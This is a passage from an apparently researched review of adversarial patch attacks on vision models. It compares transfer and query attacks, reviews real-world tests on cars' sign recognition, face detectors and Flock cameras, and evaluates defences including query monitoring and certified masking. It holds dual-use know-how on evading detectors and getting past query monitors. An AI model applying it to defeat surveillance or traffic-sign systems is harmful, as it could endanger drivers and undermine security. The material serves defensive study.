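The closest counterpart with patches is in the detector experiments of Wu and colleagues. They made patches on two versions of Faster R-CNN and on retrained copies of both. Each detector was therefore tested with a white-box patch and with a patch from a network that had the same architecture but different weights. The table gives average precision for detecting people, and the retained effect excludes the damage a plain grey patch does.

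| Target | Grey patch | White-box patch | Patch made with other weights | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | 45.9 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 0.96 |
| R50-C4, retrained | 49.6 | 23.9 | 24.5 | 0.98 |
| R50-FPN | 50.0 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 0.93 |
| R50-FPN, retrained | 50.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 0.98 |

These values are close to the 0.97 in RAND's experiment, even though the networks, the task and the kind of attack were different. YOLOv3 seems to be an exception, because its patch did less damage to the retrained copy of YOLOv3 than YOLOv2's patch did. If a white-box patch for that copy would have done at least as much damage as YOLOv2's, the retained effect was at most 0.67.

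Results vary far more when the architecture is unknown. The four original detectors, all trained on the same photos, give twelve pairs of surrogate and target. The retained effect ranges from 0.17 to 1.17, with a median of about 0.73, compared with 0.88 for RAND. The average across the twelve pairs is 0.75, but it would be 1.00 if a researcher reported only the best of the three surrogates for each target. Patches would then seem to lose nothing, on average, when the network is unknown.

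A patch made on two surrogates did not reliably match one made on the better surrogate alone. On YOLOv3, the patch from YOLOv2 had a retained effect of 0.99 and the patch from R50-FPN had 0.53, but a patch made on both reached only 0.56. On R50-C4, the joint patch reached 1.21, slightly better than the patch from either surrogate alone.

*AdvSerial*, a newer paper, compares clothing textures. On YOLOv2, the white-box texture hid the person in 89.71% of cases, a texture made on YOLOv5 in 87.05% and a grey control in 13.33%. After subtracting the control, the YOLOv5 texture retained 0.97 of the white-box effect, and a texture made on Deformable DETR retained about 0.80. Both values are high partly because the textures are so large, but textures made on YOLO still transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN in the same tests.

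### Query patches against white-box patches

A query attack optimises the patch on the target itself, so any loss comes from the limited search rather than from differences between networks. Lapid and colleagues compared their generator-based query attack with two white-box methods on the same five detectors. One optimises pixels freely. The other searches an image generator, as the query attack does, but uses the detector's gradients. The table again gives average precision for people, and its last two columns compare the query attack with whichever white-box method lowered that precision more.

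| Detector | No patch | White-box, pixels | White-box, generator | Query, best of 8 runs | Query, mean of 8 runs | Retained effect, best | Retained effect, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0 | 8.4 | 16.9 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0 | 11.3 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 25.1 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0 | 25.6 | 36.1 | 28.6 | 32.5 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| SSD | 72.4 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 37.2 | 40.5 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
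| DETR | 95.4 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 57.3 | 65.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The white-box methods and Sparse-RS ran only at their default settings, so the mean is a fairer basis for comparison than the best run. The attack by Lapid and colleagues beat one white-box method and lost to the other on each detector, although they say it beat the white-box approaches on YOLOv5s and SSD.

Comparing the two generator methods is a better way to measure how much gradients help, because both must produce natural-looking images. In the best query run, the retained effect relative to the white-box generator is 0.92, 0.98, 1.13 and 0.96 on the four CNN detectors. So part of the gap on Tiny-YOLOv3 in the table comes from the requirement to look natural, which the pixel method doesn't have.

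The ratio for DETR is weak evidence about black-box attacks. The white-box methods lowered DETR's score by less than 10 points, and patches from a weak random search lowered it by almost 7. Using those patches as a rough control would raise the ratio for the best run from 4 to 11. The default settings probably did not suit a transformer-based detector.

Kumar and colleagues obtained a similar result with a classifier for photos of distracted drivers. Their query patch lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 97.63% to 51.20%, while a white-box patch made with Brown and colleagues' method lowered it only to 65.70%. The retained effect, the ratio of the two drops, is 46.43/31.93, or 1.45. A white-box attacker could ignore the gradients and run the same query attack on a private copy of the target, so a ratio this far above 1 suggests that the white-box patch was poorly optimised or that the two patches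 were not compared under equal conditions.

The retained effect of HARDBEAT, the label-only attack by Tao and colleagues, can't be calculated because they give no white-box success rates for their classifiers. They do mention that a white-box attack also had limited success on the class pairs where HARDBEAT failed, so some of those failures came from the robustness of the class pair and not from the missing gradients. Their results also suggest, indirectly, that HARDBEAT's patches are weaker than white-box patches. SentiNet, a defence that cuts out the most influential part of an image and pastes it onto others, had an average detection accuracy of 50.53% on HARDBEAT's patches, while its developers reported detecting 98.5% of white-box patches. Tao and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a weaker link between their patches and the chosen class. The two figures come from different experiments,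 so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Why the results vary so much

Transfer and query attacks lose effect for different reasons. More queries can bring a query patch closer to a white-box patch, because the target's outputs show whether each change helped. A transferred patch may not improve with more computing on the surrogate, and beyond some point it can get worse. This difference explains why Lapid and colleagues' results on CNN detectors are close together while Wu and colleagues' transfer results vary widely.

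The measure also compresses differences near its limits. RAND's target had ten classes, so random guessing would have been right 10% of the time. The white-box attack reduced accuracy to 8% and the black-box attack to 18%, and neither could have lowered it much further. A large clothing texture can compress differences in a detector's success rate in the same way. Attacks that force one chosen class avoid this ceiling, and the gap can then be very large. In Croce and colleagues' tests on VGG, basic transfer patches succeeded 3.3% of the time and query patches 70.8%, so the transfer patches must have achieved only a small part of the success rate that was possible.

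### Which route would an attacker choose?

The choice depends on access to the target and on whether one patch must work in many scenes.

| Access to the target | One patch for many scenes | A separate patch for each known scene |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | White-box universal patch | White-box patch for that image |
| Many queries, with scores | Query attack, if the service allows perhaps millions of queries | Query attack with hundreds or thousands of queries |
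| Few queries, or labels only | Patch from surrogates, tested on the target | Patch from surrogates, then refined by queries |
| No contact | Transfer attack | Transfer attack |

An attacker who has the network's weights has little reason to use anything other than a white-box attack. MohajerAnsari and colleagues consider white-box universal patches useful when gradients are available or when someone wants a single reusable sticker, but less representative of attacks on commercial detectors. Their own method makes a separate patch for each image, which suits only an attacker who can edit the image or knows the scene in advance.

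Query attackers can get by with fewer queries if they accept a more conspicuous patch. In MohajerAnsari and colleagues' tests on YOLOv5, fixing the patch at 14.8% of the image cut the median number of queries from 1,079 to 133, using the higher of the study's two sets of counts, but the success rate fell from 77.5% to 71.1%. The kind of feedback the attacker receives matters even more. Suya and colleagues report that, among noise attacks limited to 10,000 queries, the best attack given only the predicted label succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks given all the scores succeeded almost every time.

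Combining surrogates with queries is usually better than using queries alone. Suya and colleagues first made adversarial images on four surrogates and sent them to the target, then ran a query attack only on the images that had failed. This reduced the average from 2,317 queries to 117, with a success rate of 100% in both cases. These were again noise attacks, but *IAP* (2025) applies the same idea to patches that are hard to see. It uses a surrogate to choose the patch's position, optimises the patch on the surrogate for 400 steps, and finishes with 200 steps that use at most 12,000 queries in total.

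Even a few queries to the target can help an attacker, who can use the results to choose the best of several surrogates. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, choosing the best of three would have raised the average retained effect from 0.75 to 1.00. This choice would be unfair in a test of pure transfer because it depends on the target's results.

An attacker who has no contact with the target network can spend more time on surrogates, but this may help little, as with the third surrogate that Zhu and colleagues tried. The attacker also cannot test the patch on the target beforehand. A patch made with a poorly chosen surrogate may keep little of the white-box effect, and the attacker could not tell this from the results on the surrogate.

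## Do patches work on deployed systems whose networks are secret?

Some patches work on deployed systems, but usually only on particular products or at short range. In the largest test on commercial cars, 28 of 30 set-ups failed every time and the other two succeeded every time. Patches made using public face detectors also hid faces from phones and a surveillance camera, but the published success rates were measured on research detectors, not on those devices. Printed patches can fail even when the attacker knows everything about the network, because the camera may not capture the pattern clearly enough.

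### What a deployed system adds to the network

In a deployed system, the network is one step in a longer process. A printer reproduces the digital patch, a camera photographs it, and software resizes the picture before passing it to the network. Other software compares the network's scores with a threshold and often combines the results of many frames before the system reacts. The attacker usually doesn't know the settings of any of these steps.

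Printers, lighting and cameras change colours. *Got My “Invisibility” Patch* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared coloured and black-and-white patches for hiding faces. The coloured ones worked less well in both bright and dim light. The researchers suggest that part of a coloured patch's effect depends on exact colours, which the camera does not reproduce.

The farther a patch is from the camera, the fewer pixels show its pattern. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree field of view takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide. A patch one metre wide spans about 55 pixels at 30 metres and about 14 at 120 metres. If the software shrinks the picture to a width of 640 pixels, these figures fall to about 18 and fewer than 5. Fine details that matter to the network may then disappear, even if a person can still see that the object carries a pattern.

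Whether a drop in confidence matters depends on the system's threshold. A patch that lowers a detector's confidence from 0.89 to 0.40 hides the person from a system with a threshold of 0.50, but not from one with a threshold of 0.25. A test that reports only the drop in confidence therefore doesn't show whether the patch would hide anyone from a particular product.

### Hiding a face from phones and a surveillance camera

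Ma and colleagues attacked face detection, the step that finds a face in a picture before any other software tries to identify the person. They used three public face detectors as surrogates and tried to make the patch work on others by changing what all three responded to. For each surrogate, the program calculates a heat map of the areas that contribute most to the detection. Let $A^r$ be one of the network's internal feature maps, $Z$ the number of positions in it and $y$ the highest face probability in the image. The heat map $H$ is

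$$H=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_r \alpha_r A^r\Big),\qquad \alpha_r=\frac1Z\sum_{a,b}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^r_{ab}}$$

The program combines the three heat maps and changes the patch to make the combined map as even as possible, so that the network's response no longer concentrates on the face. The method uses gradients, both as the weights $\alpha_r$ and in the optimiser, although the researchers contrast it with gradient-based attacks. Its loss is new because it targets the heat map rather than the detector's final score.

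Each patch was two printed pieces, one for each cheek, measuring 5 by 6 centimetres. The program optimised them on eight photos of the wearer, which took about 15 minutes on a server processor. The method therefore produces a patch for one person's face, and the tests do not show that it would work on anyone else's.

Seventeen volunteers took part in the study. The researchers tested the built-in camera apps of four phones and a laptop, a photo-editing app, a payment app and a surveillance camera that also measures body temperature. When the volunteers wore the optimised patches, the systems stopped detecting their faces. The surveillance camera's temperature sensor also stopped working, because it depends on face detection. For comparison, the volunteers wore no patch or one with a random pattern. The systems still detected faces with the random patches, so covering part of the cheeks was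 not enough to explain the effect.

Ma and colleagues describe the results on commercial systems as consistent, but support this with example images rather than success rates. They measured success rates on two research detectors that they had not used as surrogates. They took 200 photos at each of three distances, and the success rate reached 97.5% at 60 centimetres. At that distance, adding a second surrogate improved the success rate by 40%, and adding a third improved it by a further 12%.

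They also recorded videos in which the wearer moved and changed expression. The detector found the face in 3 of 575 frames at 30 centimetres, 11 of 645 at 60 centimetres and 19 of 352 at 90 centimetres. Without a patch, it found the face in all 647 frames. The patch hid the face in most frames, but a system that needs only one detection would still have found it at every distance. At 30 frames per second, the 90-centimetre video would last about 12 seconds and average 1.6 detections per second.

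None of these tests went beyond 90 centimetres, which is realistic for a phone or an entrance terminal but not for most street cameras. On six newer detectors, the patches lowered confidence in most conditions. But in bright light, three detectors' confidence rose steadily as the wearer moved from 30 to 90 centimetres away. The researchers think this was because the camera captured the pattern less clearly and some detectors shrank the image further. Patches 3 or 4 centimetres wide were much less effective than those 5 centimetres wide.

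An additional processing step can help an attack. Ma and colleagues point out that commercial systems often filter out poor-quality pictures of faces. If a patch lowers the detector's confidence without hiding the face completely, this filter may then discard the picture.

### Traffic signs and cars that store them

Early evidence that patches could fool commercial cars came from tests on one system at a time. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) presents altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving conditions, and describes this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The result doesn't show how many other cars the same signs would fool.

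In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from best-selling US brands, from model years 2023 or 2024. They chose three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign: RP2, SIB and FTE. Stickers from all three had already transferred to other networks in physical tests. The attacks' code was not public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. On the networks used to make the stickers, the rebuilt versions had success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%.

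The researchers used each attack to make stickers for stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. They ran each test three times, driving each car towards the signs from about 50 metres away on the roof of a car park in sunny weather. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed to react to it. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

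| Car and sign | Does the car store detected signs? | Successful set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the average transfer rate in the original papers was 51.6%. Those earlier rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and its developers had reported success against a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars. RP2's rate was only 18.9%, but its stop-sign sticker made using Faster R-CNN fooled Car 2 in all three runs. The other success was SIB's sticker made using YOLOv5.

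The success rate on stop signs was 33% for Car 2 and zero for every other car tested. The results table includes no test with a control sticker, so some of the effect on Car 2 may have come from covering part of the sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

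#### How storing a sign affects an attack

Some of the cars displayed a sign after it had disappeared. The researchers tested this by showing a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute, and then driving past where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there. Object tracking usually keeps a detection for no more than about three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

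Storing signs makes a real sign harder to hide and a false one easier to create, because a single detection during the approach may be enough. Suppose a patch meant to hide a sign always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. Its average success rate is 50%, but the car still registers the sign every time, because it stores the sign in the first half. A patch that imitates a sign and has the same pattern of success would always work, because the car would store the false sign in the second half.

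Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula. In a simplified version, the approach has $m$ parts, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the patch succeeds in part $i$ with probability $f_i$, its chance of success over the whole approach is

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i,\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-f_i)$$

With five parts and a probability of 0.5 in each, a hiding attack succeeds in 3.1% of approaches and a false sign in 96.9%.

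These formulas treat the parts as independent, which they probably are not. A sticker that works at 20 metres in a certain light is more likely than usual to work at 15 metres in the same light. Hiding would then succeed more often than the formula predicts, and false signs would succeed less often. If success in one part always meant success in all the others, both rates would be 50%.

The researchers applied their full formula to measurements of printed stop signs between 0 and 30 metres away, assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The table compares the average success rate across distances with the calculated rate for the whole approach to the sign. The white-box columns give results for the network used to create each attack, and the transfer columns give averages for six other detectors.

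| Hiding attack | White-box, average | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, average | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 and FTE seem to do better on unknown networks than on known ones when success is measured over the whole approach. One reason is that poor performance at a single distance can ruin the overall result. In the white-box test, RP2 worked in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. One or two easily fooled detectors may also have raised the transfer average. Because the targets differ between the two settings, the table can't show how much of the white-box effect carries over to unknown networks.

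Wang and colleagues suggest that storing signs may be a major reason why the attacks did so badly on commercial cars. It cannot be the only reason, because all six attacks failed on Car 1, which did not store signs. The only car that any attack fooled did store them. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own networks, or other parts of the cars' software, must explain at least the failures on Car 1.

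The test speed also made the sign harder to hide. The cars drove at 5 mph, the car park's limit, so an approach from 50 metres took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph it would take less than 4 seconds, and the car would have fewer chances to detect the sign. By the researchers' formula, the stickers might therefore succeed more often on a real road.

SIB's developers also designed a poster that makes a detector report a sign that is not there, and the calculation gives much higher success rates for this attack. Over the whole approach, the poster's rate was 87.6% in the white-box setting and 64.2% on the six other detectors. These figures come from research detectors and the formula, because Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars.

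### A printed patch seen from a drone

Zhang and colleagues tested printed white-box patches at RAND, so an unknown network could not have caused any failure. They made the patches for three Faster R-CNN detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images. Adding the patches digitally to images from the training sets reduced mAP to nearly zero on all three detectors.

They then printed the patches, attached them to a Jeep or placed them along its route, and filmed the Jeep from a drone at up to 400 feet. Without patches, all three detectors located the Jeep in most frames, although one often labelled it a building. At low altitude, the patches interfered with detection. In the examples at 100 feet (30 metres), the detectors split the Jeep into two objects but did not miss it altogether. Above about 100 feet, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer capture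 their patterns clearly.

As in Yuan and Zhang's tests of printed patches, patches that worked digitally did not work reliably in the real world. Zhang and colleagues give no detection rates for the printed patches in their drone trial, so the size of the loss is unknown. The loss also can't be attributed to printing alone, because the digital tests used the detectors' own training images, while the drone filmed desert and dense foliage that two of the detectors had not been trained to handle.

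The researchers infer that hiding something from distant military sensors might take a patch the size of a football field, which would be too large for a moving vehicle. The size needed depends on the camera as well as the distance. A stronger zoom captures more detail of the vehicle, but also of any patch on it. The 100-foot limit therefore applies to this camera and these patches, not to aerial cameras in general.

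Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a very good patch would fail against video. If a patch hid a vehicle in 99% of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average at 30 frames per second, which they consider enough for software to follow it.

The researchers acknowledge that this calculation assumes errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the detections may come in short bursts with long gaps between them. The result also depends on how the system uses the detections. If it reacts only after three in a row, to avoid false alarms, it would react about once every nine hours under the same assumption. Combining frames can therefore help either the attacker or the defender, and an attacker who does not know the system's rule cannot tell which of them it will help.

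### noRecognition: what did the tests show?

noRecognition is a clothing project by Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional who wants to create patterns that hide people from surveillance software. In June 2026, Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) described how Swearingen's program put generated patterns on pictures of people in plain clothes and recorded how ten AI models responded. Tests of printed fabric with physical cameras were still a goal.

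By August, the number of models had risen to 11. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) described the clothes' patterns as "good enough to scramble 11 computer vision models". Swearingen told the same outlet that a pattern that beats one model often fails on others, and that the search for one that works on many was still going on, so the figure probably doesn't mean that one shirt defeats all 11.

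The scores also come from attacks on known networks. According to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, the project states that it simulates the printing and filming and has full access to the models' weights. At best, a detector extracted from a real surveillance camera missed the person in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%). Using a detector from a real product makes the test more realistic, but the attack is still white-box.

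Accounts of the 11 targets conflict. Assodigitale mentions police body cameras and number-plate readers made by Flock, a US surveillance company. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog post about the project, instead lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognisers. If that list is correct, none of the scores concern vehicles. The blog also describes a useful control, subtracting the effect of a plain black garment, but does not make clear whether the 61.7% includes this correction.

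In the best-known demonstration, Swearingen's team drove a Toyota Yaris covered in one of the patterns past a Flock camera on August 7, 2026, during the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, as TechSpot reported.

News outlets described the outcome differently. Assodigitale wrote that the car triggered no alert, while Bitdefender wrote that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. A system can detect and log a car without sending an alert, for example if nobody is looking for that car, so the two descriptions are not equivalent. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* noted that the project had not published the raw logs, a complete video or an independent audit. Yet Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* described the patterns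 as scrambling Flock cameras' detection software in general.

The public evidence that a pattern can affect a deployed camera is one reported test with one car. Stronger evidence would come from driving the same car past the camera repeatedly with the pattern, without it, and with an ordinary design of similar contrast, then checking the camera's logs. Even this would not show that the clothes work, because hiding a person is a different task from hiding a car.

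### How serious is the practical risk?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. Besides the problem of distance, they argue that attackers need knowledge that is hard to get and often have cheaper and more effective ways to hide something. A printed pattern also does not fool radar. They could not reproduce some of the published attacks they tried, and suspect that researchers selected their best examples.

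Other researchers see a more immediate danger. Ma and colleagues warn that face patches could help people evade surveillance or criminal investigations, though they say the patches could also protect privacy. Wang and colleagues found that the stop-sign function of one popular car was more vulnerable to two of the attacks than the research networks in the original papers, and reported this to the manufacturer.

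Much of the disagreement comes from the different situations these groups studied. Somebody using an entrance terminal stands close to the camera, and a car passes within a few metres of a stop sign, so the camera can capture the pattern in far more detail than a camera on a distant aircraft might. A terminal may also operate without staff, whereas in RAND's scenario people review the AI system's detections. But human review does not help much against a successful hiding attack, because there is no detection to review.

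How reliable a patch must be also depends on what happens when it fails. A military unit that hides a valuable vehicle may lose it after one detection. Someone who puts a sticker on a public stop sign may do harm even if only one common model misses the sign. The harm still depends on a driver or an automated car relying on the system, since a person can usually recognize a stop sign with stickers on it.

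RAND's argument about cheaper methods is strong where an attacker can cover the object. It also applies to traffic signs, because someone could remove a stop sign or cover it completely. Ma and colleagues' optimised patches work better than random patches covering the same part of the face, but the researchers would need to compare them with a scarf or a large mask to show a practical advantage.

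RAND's conclusion also doesn't cover false objects, because Zhang and colleagues studied only attacks that hide objects. According to Wang and colleagues' formula, false signs are the greater threat to cars that store what they detect. Testing false signs on several commercial cars would therefore be more informative about this risk than further tests of hiding attacks.

RAND's scepticism about patches is reasonable for hiding a vehicle from a distant aircraft, although its drone trial was small. It is less convincing for cameras at close range, where patches developed using public networks have fooled commercial products. Even at close range, an attacker cannot rely on a patch without testing it against the product.

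## Does keeping the network secret protect it?

Secrecy stops an attacker from computing exact gradients through the target network, but it does not stop transfer attacks, or query attacks if the attacker can see the network's outputs. The owner can make querying slower and more expensive, but that makes no difference to an attacker who never contacts the target. The strongest defences that do not rely on secrecy come with a proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the answer. On ImageNet, the best of these proofs cover 53% to 65% of images, for patches that take up about 2% of the picture.

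### What secrecy blocks and what it leaves open

In RAND's experiment on whole-image noise, Zhang and colleagues found that not knowing the network handicapped the attacker only slightly. They still recommend that the US Department of Defense protect its networks' weights and training data, because each missing piece of information forces the attacker to use more resources. They add that the department should weigh the cost of this secrecy against its benefit.

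Attackers can also get hold of the secret network itself. The noRecognition project reportedly had detector weights that came from a real surveillance camera, and any company that sells devices with the network inside runs the same risk.

| Measure | Effect on query attacks | Effect on transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights secret | None, the attack does not need them | None, the attack does not need them |
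| Keeping the architecture and training data secret | None | A good surrogate is harder to find |
| Hiding or blurring the scores | The attack needs more queries | None |
| Limiting the number of queries | The attack is slower or impossible | None |
| Detecting repeated, similar queries | The service may reject the queries | None |

### Making queries more expensive

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that a defender can easily hinder score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise to them. If a detector's confidence is 0.78 with one version of a patch and 0.84 with another, a service that rounds to one decimal place returns 0.8 for both. If the service instead adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every score, the attacker has to send each version about 22 times and average the answers to reduce the standard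 error of the measured difference to half the true difference.

A service can also return only the label. Hard-label attacks such as HARDBEAT still work, but they often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, which the owner may notice.

Monitoring systems store a compact fingerprint of every query, then reject any new query that is too similar to an earlier one, or ban the account that sent it. They seemed very effective at first. The developers of one system estimated that even the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for the system's daily reset (reported in Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*). But Feng and colleagues showed that attackers can use the rejections to learn what a system counts as similar. On four monitoring systems, this raised the success rate of the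 best attacks from almost 0% to almost 100%.

The newer system by Lee, Fang and Chang also checks whether the scores of successive similar queries depend on one another. The scores do when a program chooses each query based on earlier answers, but not when a security camera sends many nearly identical frames. The system detected up to 100% of attacks and raised false alarms on at most 6% of harmless sequences, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier systems. At a 6% false alarm rate, if one sequence in 1,000 is an attack, the owner gets about 60 false alarms for each real attack. The tests used attacks that add noise to a whole image, so they don't show how well such a system would detect a search for a universal patch, which may put each candidate patch on many different photos.

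None of this helps against a patch made on surrogates. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced query monitoring in 2019, therefore proposes combining it with a separate defence against transfer. Monitoring also fails if the network runs on the device, not on the maker's server, and the attacker can buy the product and test patches on it at home.

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) assume that secrecy and monitoring stop other attacks, and train the network to resist transfer from public surrogates. Each training step combines ordinary images with adversarial images made on one of a few public networks. On ImageNet, the resulting network kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack they tried, while the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture kept 36% and an undefended one 0%. It lost only about 2 points of accuracy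 on unaltered images. The attacks came from 24 public networks, three of which had been used in training. These results are for faint noise rather than patches, and they assume that the attacker cannot train a surrogate.

### RAND's tests of two defences

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences of their own, again with noise on small CIFAR-10 pictures, so the results may not apply to patches.

One defence is to keep spare networks. The owner splits the training data into several parts, trains a network on each part and uses only one network. If somebody steals its weights, the owner swaps in another, and the thief's attack has to transfer to the new network. With three networks, each trained on a third of the data, accuracy under the black-box attack was 10% to 12%, hardly better than random guessing. For a single network trained on all the data, accuracy was 18%.

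Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller training sets and suggest keeping spares only if a white-box attack is very likely. Even then the gain may be small, because in their main experiment an attacker who lacked only the weights did almost as much damage as one who had them.

The other defence shuffles the pixels of every image before the network processes it, in an order that the attacker cannot easily copy. The researchers report that this made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the network, but they give no figure. Shuffling also destroys the local patterns that CNNs rely on, and it lowered the network's accuracy by 20%. If that means percentage points, as it does for most of their figures, accuracy fell from 73% to 53%. The order of the pixels must also stay secret. An attacker who learned it could include the shuffling in the optimisation, because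 gradients can pass through a rearrangement of pixels.

### Training on patches and finding them

Adversarial training can use patched images instead of images with faint noise. NIST counts adversarial training among the most promising defences against adversarial examples in general, but notes that it reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Lee and colleagues developed *IPG*, a faster method of making patches, for this training. They assume a white-box attacker because a defender cannot know how much the attacker knows. They also argue that the training needs many different patches because a single patch tends to exploit only certain weaknesses of a network.

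Another approach is to find the patch and cover or remove it before classifying the image. Kumar and Agarwal studied how well a program can tell whether an image contains a patch. A network turned each image into a list of features, and a simple classifier labelled the image as clean or patched. They trained the program on one of the ten ready-made patches from their transfer tests and tested it on the other nine, repeating this for each patch. The table shows the share of correct answers for the best combination of network and classifier.

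| Test | Network | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patch in training and test | VGG16 | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Unseen patches | ViT | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Unseen patches, with noise added to the images | ViT | about 74% | about 71% |

If clean and patched images are equally common, guessing is right 50% of the time, so the program lost about two fifths of its advantage over guessing on new patches. A defender could probably do better by training on more than one patch. But all ten patches came from the same earlier project and the same three old CNNs, and a patch made by a different method might be harder to recognise. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the near-perfect results on known patches can give a false sense of security.

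They report no test against an attacker who knew of the defence. Such tests matter because, as NIST notes, researchers have repeatedly published defences that held against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), patches adapted to each defence substantially bypassed many of those tested. SAC, which locates and removes patches, failed easily, while PAD remained largely effective. DIFFender, which uses an image generator with random steps, was harder to bypass than a similar defence because the randomness makes it harder for the attacker to optimise a patch.

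*SpaNN* (2025) presents a patch detector and does test it in this way. Making the patches harder for SpaNN to detect weakened their effect on the object detector faster than it weakened SpaNN's ability to find them. The same patches evaded two older patch detectors much more often than those detectors' original papers had reported, even though the patches had not been optimised against either one.

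An attacker may not need to adapt to the defence if the patch is faint enough. The hard-to-see white-box patches in *IAP* had high success rates against all six defences tested. Against SAC they succeeded every time, while the next-best attack succeeded in 11.6% of attempts.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size, whatever its colours and position, can change the answer for a particular image. Knowing how the defence works does not help an attacker who stays within that size. PatchCleanser, which works with any image classifier, provides such a proof by covering parts of the image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies PatchCleanser to images of 32 by 32 pixels and patches of 5 by 5.

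The defence uses 36 square masks in a six-by-six grid. Each is 9 pixels wide, and neighbouring masks start 5 pixels apart. Wherever the patch lies, at least one mask covers it completely. For instance, a patch over pixels 9 to 13 just fits under the mask over pixels 5 to 13. The program then works as follows:

1. It classifies the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
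2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the answer never changes, the program returns it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, the program returns the majority answer.

To certify an image, the owner classifies the clean version with every single mask and every pair of masks, which makes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 combinations. The image is certified if the classifier gives the correct label $y$ every time. Now let $x$ be the clean image, $x'$ the same image with a patch, and $m^*$ a mask that covers the patch. With the patch hidden, the two images are identical:

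$$x'\odot m^* = x\odot m^*$$

Every answer that involves $m^*$ is therefore $y$, with or without a second mask. So if all 36 answers agree, they agree on $y$. A wrong answer cannot pass the test in step 2, because adding $m^*$ changes it to $y$, but the answer under $m^*$ always passes. If the majority answer is wrong, the answer under $m^*$ is in the minority and passes the test, so the program returns $y$. If the majority answer is $y$, all the minority answers are wrong and fail, so the program again returns $y$.

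The proof requires a classifier that stays accurate on masked images. An ordinary classifier does not do this on traffic signs, because a single mask can hide the digits of a speed limit. With a normally trained ResNet-50, the method certified only 4.8% of images. Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on images covered by pairs of these masks, which raised the certified share to 60.0%. Accuracy on clean images with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The defended network classified 85.7% of images correctly when they carried digital patches made on the undefended network. This is higher than 60.0% because certification covers the worst possible patch.

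*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, has 81.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 53.4% certified accuracy against patches 32 pixels wide on 224-by-224 images, or about 2% of the area. For patches of about that size, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists certified accuracy of 62.1% for PatchCleanser with a vision transformer and 64.9% for a version with improved training.

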